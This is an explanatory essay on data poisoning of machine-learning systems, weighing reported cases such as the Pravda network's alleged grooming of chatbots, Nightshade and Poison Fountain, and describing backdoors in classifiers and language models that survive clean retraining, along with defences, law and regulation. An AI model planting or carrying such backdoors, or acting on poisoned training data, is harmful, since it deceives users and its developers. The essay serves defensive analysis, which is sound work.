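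The best-known count of real cases is in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop held in July 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford cyber policy programme. The report also covers two public lists as they stood that September, including a collection of 15 attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Only Tay resembled a real attack of a type that researchers study.

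The other list, the AI Incident Database, had four incidents tagged as deliberate. In one, an image search returned offensive pictures for "Jewish baby stroller", which Musser and colleagues considered a clear case of malicious data poisoning. A search engine can display planted pictures without learning anything from them, so that case may not involve training either. The other three were the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, a blockchain problem, and a deepfake made to warn people about deepfakes.

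That makes one or two cases, neither involving road signs or vehicles. The lists are clearly incomplete, since the count leaves out the attempts on Gmail, which Bursztein had described in public four years earlier. Musser and colleagues called MITRE's list a likely "severe undercount", because organisations don't want to draw attention to attacks that work.

Security companies have offered newer examples. Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, describes a case from January 2025 in which hidden instructions in code comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site, ended up in the training data of a DeepSeek model. If this is right, it would be a better example than Tay, because an outsider's public post would have changed a trained model. But Lakera is retelling other people's research, and the account needs confirmation from whoever trained the model or from an independent test. Vectra AI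 says the threat is "no longer theoretical" and cites, among other evidence, malware that researchers found in a popular model repository in May 2026. Malware is hostile code, so this is evidence of a different kind of attack.

### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that artists have started using Nightshade, a tool that alters a picture before the artist posts it. The picture looks almost the same to a person but is harder for an image-generating model to learn from. Hershkovitz describes artists' use of the tool as a defence against companies that collect their work without permission.

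Nightshade is the closest thing in actual use to the popular account of data poisoning, since outsiders put altered pictures on the public web for unknown developers to collect. Its use is well documented, but neither TechRadar nor Hershkovitz reports a measured effect on a commercial model. Artists who use it may not need such an effect, because they also get what they want if a company detects the altered pictures and discards them.

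Futurism reported in January 2026 that Poison Fountain, a project launched the week before, aimed to sabotage AI models by getting companies' web crawlers to collect faulty code. An anonymous source had told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project asks website owners to embed links that lead crawlers to the corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. It is unknown how many owners have done so or how much of the code gets past the companies' filters.

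SC Media adds that the project drew inspiration from research on how practical poisoning is. The 250-document result may not apply to it, because that result was about a backdoor and Poison Fountain aims to make models write worse code in general. For that goal, the share of bad examples probably matters more than their number, and a volunteer campaign would struggle to supply a noticeable share of the world's published code.

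TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and clean their data before training, which makes commercial models hard to poison. It considers the specialised systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies more attractive targets, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. That is plausible, but TechRadar doesn't name any attack on such a system.

### The Pravda network

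The largest reported campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the sites published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a multilingual language model. The sites copy all their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

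Several groups suspect that the articles are meant for machines. Axios reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than individual readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, telling a conference that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI". His remark is evidence of an interest in poisoning, but it doesn't show that poisoning has worked.

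The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories and reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Their summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots looked the claims up. The Alliance for Securing Democracy nevertheless cites the audit as evidence about training data in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The AI Incident Database's entry is more cautiously worded and describes the network only as "allegedly" seeding AI models.

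Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

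The questions were of three kinds. Each was asked 32 times, so the results divide as follows:

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| About well-known, widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| About obscure details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

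The criticisms of NewsGuard's method are fair, but the argument about data voids is weaker. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots would do best to pick topics that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as hostile states targeting data voids, so grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues concede that somebody could create a void on purpose. Their sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 416 responses come from 13 questions asked repeatedly, all in English.

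Neither study can show whether the network has changed a trained model. Both tested finished chatbots that could search the web, and a chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually found it through a search rather than in its training data.

The best evidence of an effect on training is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the text for open AI models, and found material from the Pravda network, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases, a major model with publicly available parameters reproduced such material almost word for word when prompted, which means it had very probably trained on it.

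DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but the recitation doesn't support a claim that strong. A model can memorise a propaganda article and still answer ordinary questions about the war correctly. It is also hard to tell where the model got the text, because the Pravda sites copy from state media. A model might recite one of their articles after training only on the original, which its publisher wrote for human readers.

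At least one developer has acted on the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing all EU-sanctioned web domains and those of the Pravda network from the training data, and describes this as the first known case of a model's makers filtering out Russian state propaganda in this way. Blocking known addresses is easy, but it doesn't catch text that has moved elsewhere. Hershkovitz cites investigations that found over 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian.

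### Whether the threat is already practical

Hershkovitz wrote *Data Poisoning Primer* for the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, with support from Israel's National Cyber Directorate and its defence ministry's research directorate. He argues that poisoning has become "a practical method" of attack. An attacker can leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it, without breaking into a protected system. A few hundred examples can be enough, and detection programs do little better than chance when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. The effect can stay dormant until a crisis. He therefore advises governments to assume that some poisoning will happen and to plan for working with unreliable systems.

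This is a reasonable argument about what attackers could do, and much of it follows from the experiments, but there is little evidence that they are already doing it. Two of the four "real-world" cases Hershkovitz presents are research. One is the 2023 study of expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots, in which the researchers poisoned only their own data. The other is a 2018 experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Poisoning changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, but only in a controlled study, as Hershkovitz makes clear.

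The remaining two cases are Tay and the Pravda network. Hershkovitz states that the Pravda operation "successfully poisons AI training data" and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warnings when asked about related content. Alyukov and colleagues did find warnings. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The other third treated the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

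Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent attacks on public model repositories to contractors working for states. He names none of them. The footnote lists mostly research papers, including *BadNets*.

Alyukov and colleagues argue the opposite, at least for propaganda. A user will see a Pravda claim only after asking a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also fail. They add that the people behind Russian campaigns have reasons to exaggerate their influence, because doing so justifies their budgets and confuses researchers. A widely quoted report of "infected" chatbots helps them do that. Alarm can also lower trust in reliable news and increase support for repressive policies. Hostile groups routinely use AI for simpler jobs such as translating, writing phishing messages and adapting malware, which may do more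 damage.

This is a good argument against panic over one campaign. It doesn't apply to a backdoor, because the attacker supplies the trigger and doesn't have to wait for an ordinary user to ask an obscure question. It also doesn't apply to a company whose own training data comes from strangers, as Gmail's does.

### What companies worry about

Surveys of practitioners might fill some of the gaps in the public record, but the best-known one covered concern about attacks rather than experience of them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All the interviewers worked at Microsoft, which sells machine-learning services and had made Tay. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, most of the 28 were based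 in the United States or Europe, and none was a start-up.

The question was "Which attack would affect your org the most?", and each organisation could pick one answer from a list.

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Finding out whether someone's data was used in training | 3 |
| Altered inputs | 2 |
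| Altered physical objects | 0 |

(The answers add up to 29, so there is a small error somewhere.)

Poisoning was the most common choice, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay's fame contributed to this. One financial company said that it was worried about an "attack on Tay". No organisation chose altered physical objects such as road signs, perhaps because none of them made cars or drones. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that answered a question about protection did not secure their systems against them. One security analyst said that such attacks looked "futuristic" and was more concerned about phishing and malware.

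None of this measures how often poisoning happens. Vectra AI, which would benefit commercially from a high figure, reports finding no incidence figure in any survey or analyst source it checked.

### Rare or unseen

One possible explanation for such a short list of cases is that few people poison training data, because they have easier ways to get what they want. A criminal can send a phishing message today, whereas a poisoned picture has no effect until a developer collects it and trains on it, and the attacker may never find out whether it worked. Propagandists can influence a chatbot within a day by publishing a web page for it to retrieve. The search for swapped pictures in public image datasets, which found nothing malicious, fits this explanation.

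The other explanation is that poisoning happens but nobody sees or reports it. Musser and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Most knowledge of these attacks comes from academics, security companies and firms testing their own systems. Nobody keeps a systematic record of which datasets and models are in use, and many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack. An organisation that finds one has little reason to announce it, and some may prefer not to look. There was also no trusted forum for sharing such reports in confidence. Weak detection methods make these problems worse.

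The list of known cases can't decide between the two explanations, because an attack has to happen, be caught and become public before it gets on the list. Suppose that independent auditors examine $n$ randomly chosen systems, that a share $p$ of all systems is poisoned, and that an audit catches a poisoned system with probability $q$. The probability that the auditors find nothing is

$$(1-pq)^n$$

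If auditors examine 100 systems and find no poisoning, using methods that catch 80% of poisoned systems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of systems are poisoned. If their methods catch only 5%, the share could be as high as 59% at the same confidence level. Auditors therefore need to estimate the detection rate, $q$, first. They could do this by planting harmless poison in some companies' data, with permission from senior management, and counting how many of the companies' own teams notice.

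Random audits would show whether poisoning is common. Several participants in the 2022 workshop said they would welcome confidential reporting, which would help to distinguish attacks that nobody detects from those that companies detect but do not disclose.

A developer could test the Pravda network's effect more directly by training two small language models on the same web text, except that one training set would leave out the network's articles. Both models would then answer the same questions without web access. If the model trained on the articles repeated noticeably more of the false claims, the developer would have measured a real campaign's effect through training data.

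## How poisoning compares with exploiting a software flaw

On 7 April 2014, the makers of OpenSSL announced a bug, known as Heartbleed, that let strangers read pieces of a server's memory. OpenSSL is a free program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable when the news came out, according to *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

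A computer can test whether an encrypted connection is still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The message includes a number giving its length, and OpenSSL used that number without checking it. An attacker could send a single byte, give its length as 64,000, and receive that byte followed by thousands of others stored next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The programmers fixed the bug by adding a small check that discards any message whose stated length is too long.

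The table compares Heartbleed with a stop-sign classifier that has learned to read any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit.

| | Heartbleed | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | A missing check in the code | The training pictures, and then the classifier's parameters |
| Access the attacker needs | An internet connection to the server | A way to get pictures into the training data, and later a sign to mark |
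| When the harm happens | As soon as the attacker sends the message | When a car meets a marked sign, perhaps years after the poisoning |
| How people find it | By reading or testing the code | By examining the data, or by testing with the right mark |
| How people repair it | Install a corrected version and replace any exposed keys | Remove the bad pictures, retrain, and replace the classifier in every car |
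| Who can be warned | Anyone running the affected versions | Users of the dataset or model, if somebody knows who they are |

Exploiting Heartbleed was much easier than poisoning a model. The attacker could pick a server that was already running and get an answer in seconds, whereas a poisoner has to act before training and then wait. The flaw was also easier to confirm, because anyone could send the faulty message and see what came back. Testing a classifier for a backdoor in the same way requires knowing the trigger.

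The patch for Heartbleed stopped the leak, but a stolen encryption key still worked until the website's owner replaced it.

Heartbleed was also an accident, so it compares poorly with sabotage. A case at Juniper Networks, which Lohn also describes, is closer. Attackers broke into the company and changed its firewall code, which customers around the world then installed. One change added a secret password, which went unnoticed for two years because it looked like the debugging code that programmers often leave behind. The password worked much like a trigger, since the firewall behaved normally for everyone who didn't know it. Planted, dormant faults are therefore not new, but an engineer who found the password in the code could see what it did and delete it, which nobody can do with a backdoor spread over a network's parameters.

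### Comiter's case that nobody can patch the weakness

Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Belfer Center, 2019) makes the best-known argument that these attacks differ in kind from exploiting a software flaw. Most conventional flaws come from a mistake by a programmer or user, which somebody can find and correct. A stop-sign classifier can learn a bad rule from bad pictures without any such mistake, because the training set is its only source of information about stop signs. A developer can't remove that dependence and still have a learning system.

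Comiter adds that developers can't read a neural network as they read code, so they may be unable to tell an attack from ordinary poor performance. He also points out that the usual debate about disclosure is reversed, because a software flaw is typically secret and easy to fix once known, while the weakness in machine learning is widely known but has no known remedy.

This explains well why poisoning is possible, but "cannot be patched" is true only of the general weakness. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) distinguish between a category of flaw, such as mishandling the limits of a block of memory, and a single flaw in one product. Comiter compares a category of machine-learning flaw with individual software flaws. Programmers haven't patched memory errors as a category either, and were still making them decades after the first attacks.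 A developer can also repair an individual poisoned classifier by retraining it without the bad pictures.

His argument is also stronger for evasion than for poisoning. He stresses that attackers can fool even a model trained on data that nobody has tampered with, and his main example is tape on a stop sign. Data poisoning, however, requires tampering with the training data.

Still, software developers have made more progress against whole categories of flaw. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft, who surveyed 28 organisations, describe the company's response to Code Red, a worm that exploited a single-line error in 2001. Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months, paired its programmers with security experts, and turned the lessons into a standard process. They report that known vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista and by 91% from one version of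 Microsoft's database software to the next. These are Microsoft's figures about its own products, but they suggest that careful routines prevent many mistakes. Some programming languages also check memory limits automatically, which rules out bugs like Heartbleed in ordinary code.

No defense against poisoning is as easy to apply as those used against software flaws. The closest is to train several models separately and have them vote, which gives a limited guarantee but considerably reduces accuracy.

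### Lohn's case that poisoning is a supply-chain problem

Lohn notes that developers seldom build a system from scratch. They download a dataset, a trained model and libraries of code, and add a little of their own. In 2016, Google's engineers found that they could replace 500,000 lines of code in the company's translation service with 500, but those 500 relied on a library of 2.5 million lines, as well as on data and trained models. A developer can't check all of that, and one bad component can affect every product built on it.

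Attackers already exploit this kind of trust in ordinary software. The volunteer who maintained Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, grew tired of it and handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer added code that stole Bitcoin from users of a particular digital wallet. Other attackers upload malicious libraries under misspellings of popular libraries' names. Lohn counts at least 40 such cases between 2017 and 2020 on the main site for libraries in Python, the usual programming language for machine learning.

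On this view, a poisoned dataset is one more contaminated component, and developers can start protecting themselves before researchers can explain what neural networks learn. Lohn recommends that the US government list the datasets, models and libraries that critical systems use most, check them, and offer known-good copies from a trusted source. Digital fingerprints would show whether a copy had changed.

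That programme is more useful than declaring the problem unfixable, but the analogy behind it is weaker than Lohn allows. A fingerprint shows that a file is the same one somebody approved, and the hard part is deciding whether to approve it. Anyone who opened Event-Stream could in principle read the new code and work out what it did, whereas someone who opens a clean-label poisoned picture sees a speed-limit sign correctly labelled "speed limit". If the government approves a dataset that already contains the picture, every copy will match the fingerprint and still be poisoned.

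Relying on a few approved datasets would also increase the damage that one poisoning attack could do. Comiter warns of this risk for armed forces, which have good reasons to share expensive collections of aerial pictures. An enemy who corrupted one shared dataset could affect every system trained on it.

Lohn's examples of real attacks all involve code. Lohn wrote in 2021 that poison in the shared supply "seems inevitable". Few cases of poisoning in shared datasets have been publicly confirmed since then, though poor detection may be part of the reason.

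### Attacks that are both

Some attacks combine poisoning with a software flaw or a break-in. Suppose an intruder guesses an administrator's password, gets into the server that stores a company's road-sign pictures, and changes 100 labels to plant a backdoor. The company can respond as it would to any break-in, by changing the password and restoring the labels from a backup. But these steps don't remove the backdoor from any classifier trained in the meantime, which may already be in cars.

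| Attack | What could stop it | What still needs repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels on a server | Access controls and fingerprints of the files | Every classifier trained on the altered labels |
| Someone swaps a finished model while a customer downloads it | An encrypted connection and a fingerprint | Any product already using the false copy |
| A trigger appears only when a program shrinks the picture | A safer method of shrinking | Every classifier trained with the old method |
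| A crawler collects a doctored picture that looks normal | No standard security measure reliably does | Every classifier trained on the picture |

The swapped model takes the least work to fix, because the customer only has to download the right file and has no data to clean. The shrinking attack involves both poisoning and a software flaw. Lohn reasonably treats it as a flaw in the image libraries, because better code prevents it, but it does its damage by poisoning the training data.

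Lohn is mostly right about how poison gets in, and Comiter about what it leaves behind. Comiter grants that intruders can use conventional break-ins to alter a dataset or replace a model, and that conventional defences make such attacks harder. Neither argument helps much with the popular account of data poisoning in the last row, where the outsider doesn't break into anything and the developer's own program fetches the picture.

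A company that discovers an intruder also needs a record of which classifiers it trained on which version of the data. Without one, it has to retrain all of them or guess which ones were affected.

### Removing the pictures and retraining

The most reliable repair is to remove the poisoned pictures and train a new classifier from scratch, but this works only if the developer finds nearly all of them. In the earlier example, 100 pictures of stop signs with a yellow square were labeled "speed limit". If a reviewer finds 80 of them, correcting their labels is better than deleting them.

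| What the developer does with the 80 | Marked signs labelled "speed limit" | Marked signs labelled "stop" | Best-fitting probability of "stop" for a marked sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes them | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects their labels | 20 | 80 | 0.8 |

After the deletion, the remaining 20 pictures with a yellow square are all labelled "speed limit", so a classifier can still lower its loss by learning to link the square to that label. Twenty may be too few for a network to learn the link, but the developer can't count on that. After the correction, most marked signs are labelled "stop", so a classifier that treats marked signs alike does best by classifying them as "stop". The network could still memorise the 20 bad pictures, but that would be of little use to the attacker on a real road. Correcting labels doesn't work against clean-label poisoning, where the labels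 are already correct.

A backdoor is easier to remove when the developer knows the trigger. If it is a yellow square, the developer can search the dataset for yellow squares and, after retraining, paste them onto test pictures to check that the backdoor has gone. A developer who has found a few clean-label poisons can use them to find others, as the SAGE method does.

Retraining can be expensive. Musser and colleagues warn that it may also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs and may sometimes not be feasible. They expect developers to leave some systems in use with known weaknesses and to limit the damage in other ways. For a road-sign classifier, that could mean relying on a map of known stop signs until a new version is ready.

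### Fine-tuning, pruning and unlearning

Methods that need less computation start from the poisoned classifier and try to remove only the backdoor. One such method, fine-tuning, continues the training on clean pictures. Each training step responds only to the pictures in it, so if none contains a yellow square, no penalty pushes the classifier to change its answer for marked signs. The backdoor may fade as the parameters change for other reasons, or it may stay.

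Recent experiments with language models fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch to German. It faded only slowly under ordinary training but almost disappeared when they trained against it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor outlasted three stages of clean training. Clean training is therefore an unreliable repair unless it happens to oppose the planted behaviour. Developers can oppose that behaviour deliberately only if they know what it is, so suspecting an attack is not enough.

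In pruning, a developer runs clean pictures through the network and deletes the neurons that hardly respond. These may include the neurons that respond to the trigger, since *BadNets* found groups that were active only when the yellow square was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) combined pruning with fine-tuning and in some cases cut the attack success rate to 0%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.4%. It also showed that an attacker can defeat pruning on its own by training the network to use the same neurons for both the trigger and ordinary pictures. To do this, the attacker must control the training, so the method isn't available to someone who only plants pictures in a public library.

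Machine unlearning tries to produce the classifier that the developer would have got without certain examples. Splitting the data makes an exact version possible. If 50 models each learn from a separate part of the training set and vote, the developer can delete ten bad pictures and retrain at most ten of the models. For a single large network, researchers use approximations. One of the simplest reverses the usual training step for each bad example $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$:

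$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

Training would subtract the last term to make the recorded label more likely. Adding it makes that label less likely, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. But one reversed step doesn't undo the bad example's influence on all the later training steps, and a large step can damage the classifier's other abilities.

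*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of indiscriminate or targeted poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computing time. The result is especially discouraging because unlearning starts from a list of the bad examples, which a real developer would first have to compile.

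### Giving a poisoned model a number

When someone finds a flaw like Heartbleed, it gets an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue run by MITRE. Heartbleed's number is CVE-2014-0160. The number lets the people who found the flaw, the program's maker and its users refer to the same flaw. Many security programs identify the version of each piece of software on a company's computers and look up its entries. According to Spring and colleagues, US government rules to patch all known vulnerabilities generally apply to flaws with a CVE number.

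The CVE catalogue already covers ordinary bugs in machine-learning libraries. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if it also covered flaws in what a system has learned. Most of them worked at or with the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that can issue CVE numbers. They considered assigning a number to an algorithm and assigning one to a finished model.

The algorithm was gradient descent, which trains nearly all neural networks by lowering the loss step by step. CERT had published a notice that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. The notice seemed to qualify for a number under the catalogue's rules. But nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for correcting it, and no correction was known. There was also no list of users to warn, because companies rarely disclose which algorithms are in their products.

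The severity score was also a problem. The standard system uses eight questions about how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, and assumes a reasonable worst case. Gradient descent is used in so many products that the worst case might be a car crash, so the flaw got the maximum score of 10, compared with 7.5 for Heartbleed. Spring and colleagues suspect that the scoring system is at fault.

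A finished model looks like a better candidate for a vulnerability number, because it is a file with a version. The test case was a real experiment in which a pattern on a T-shirt hid its wearer from two popular detectors. Advice could be specific, such as using infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is less likely to fool. But people had copied and adapted the detectors many times, and nobody had a list of the copies or the products that contained them. Every known model was also vulnerable to some attack of this type, so every new release would have an entry for an unfixed vulnerability. Researchers might stop sharing their models if a vulnerability number seemed likely to hurt their reputation.

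Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation. Some of CERT's analysts thought the algorithm's weakness belonged in a separate catalogue of general categories. Musser and colleagues later reported that participants in their 2022 workshop preferred to adapt the existing processes rather than build new ones for machine learning.

Both tests concern evasion. A poisoned dataset may be easier to handle, because it usually has a maintainer and a version, and the maintainer can repair it by releasing a new version without the bad pictures. Spring and colleagues leave open whether a training dataset should have its own number. Several maintainers added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them about expired domains, which is encouraging. But a list of links fits poorly in a catalogue of versions, because two developers who use the same list on different days may get different pictures.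 The maintainer also can't warn people who trained a model on the data and never said so.

A warning may not reach the right person even inside a company. Some organisations in Microsoft's interviews expected their suppliers to handle attacks on machine learning, and many security analysts assumed that popular libraries were already secure against them. To check whether a warning applies to them, companies could keep an inventory of the datasets and models in each product, as some already do for software components.

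### Whether publishing a misleading picture is hacking

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) explains the two provisions most relevant here. One covers obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other covers knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue under the Act, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

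An intruder who breaks into a server to alter labels has clearly accessed it without authorisation. On most readings, so have attackers who used Heartbleed to extract private data from servers. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) also call swapping a model during download an apparently straightforward violation.

By contrast, someone who puts a misleading picture on their own website doesn't access the developer's computer. The developer's crawler visits the website and copies the picture, so the provision on access very probably doesn't apply. Buying an expired domain doesn't change this, because the buyer has the right to use the site.

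Uploading the picture to somebody else's platform used to be legally riskier. American appeals courts disagreed about whether people exceed their authorised access when they use a system for a forbidden purpose, for example by breaking its terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took the narrower view. It decided that a police officer who looked up a number plate in an official database in return for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his motive. A member who uploads a doctored photograph to a street-picture platform is similarly using access they have. But the Court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a system off limits.

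The provision on damage is harder to dismiss. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues considered an experiment in which poisoned records changed the medicine doses recommended for a tenth of patients by 359%. They thought this "could plausibly" be a violation if prosecutors could argue that the poisoned examples were code. Prosecutors may not need that argument, since the provision also covers "information", which surely includes pictures. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A classifier that misreads marked stop signs fits that definition fairly well.

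The defence would have good arguments too. The developer chose to copy the picture, and the training program worked as its programmers intended. A person who posts a picture may have no idea who will collect it, so it is hard to prove that they intended to damage a particular computer. Siva Kumar and colleagues also ask when harmless inputs become malicious in a system that learns from the public, as Tay apparently did. An artist who alters pictures to interfere with image generators might face the same accusation as a saboteur.

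Publishing misleading pictures is probably not unauthorised access, but it might count as unlawful damage if prosecutors could prove intent. Musser and colleagues advise against a new law on "AI hacking" because it could easily criminalise harmless behaviour, and they expect other laws to cover most malicious attacks. Fraud is an obvious candidate when the attacker wants money, and somebody who marks a real stop sign to cause a crash has committed a crime whether or not poisoning the dataset was also a crime.

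### What the EU requires and what US agencies advise

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk AI systems accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. It names data poisoning, the poisoning of ready-trained components, and altered inputs. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate and does not prescribe a test, which is understandable because researchers have no test that would catch every backdoor.

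These duties are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the stop-sign classifier in a car, even after those dates. The Act leaves vehicles under the EU's existing system for approving new car models. It only requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. A company that sells hiring software will therefore have an explicit duty to guard against data poisoning, while a carmaker's duty will depend on rules made under vehicle law.

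The 2025 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners is voluntary and more practical. It covers the supply of outside data, maliciously altered data, and drift, the gradual change that makes old training data a poor match for current conditions. Its recommendations include getting data from reliable sources, recording where it came from, checking that files haven't changed, digitally signing approved revisions, restricting who can edit the data, encrypting it, and regularly reassessing the risks.

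Most of these measures would be familiar to anyone who protects company records, which supports Lohn's view that existing methods can do much to help. They would hinder an intruder who wants to change labels on a server, and the records of origin would help a company find the affected classifiers afterwards. The measures offer less protection against a doctored picture that a developer collects from the open web. A digital signature can prove which employee approved the picture, but the employee may have approved it because it looked like a normal photograph of a road sign.
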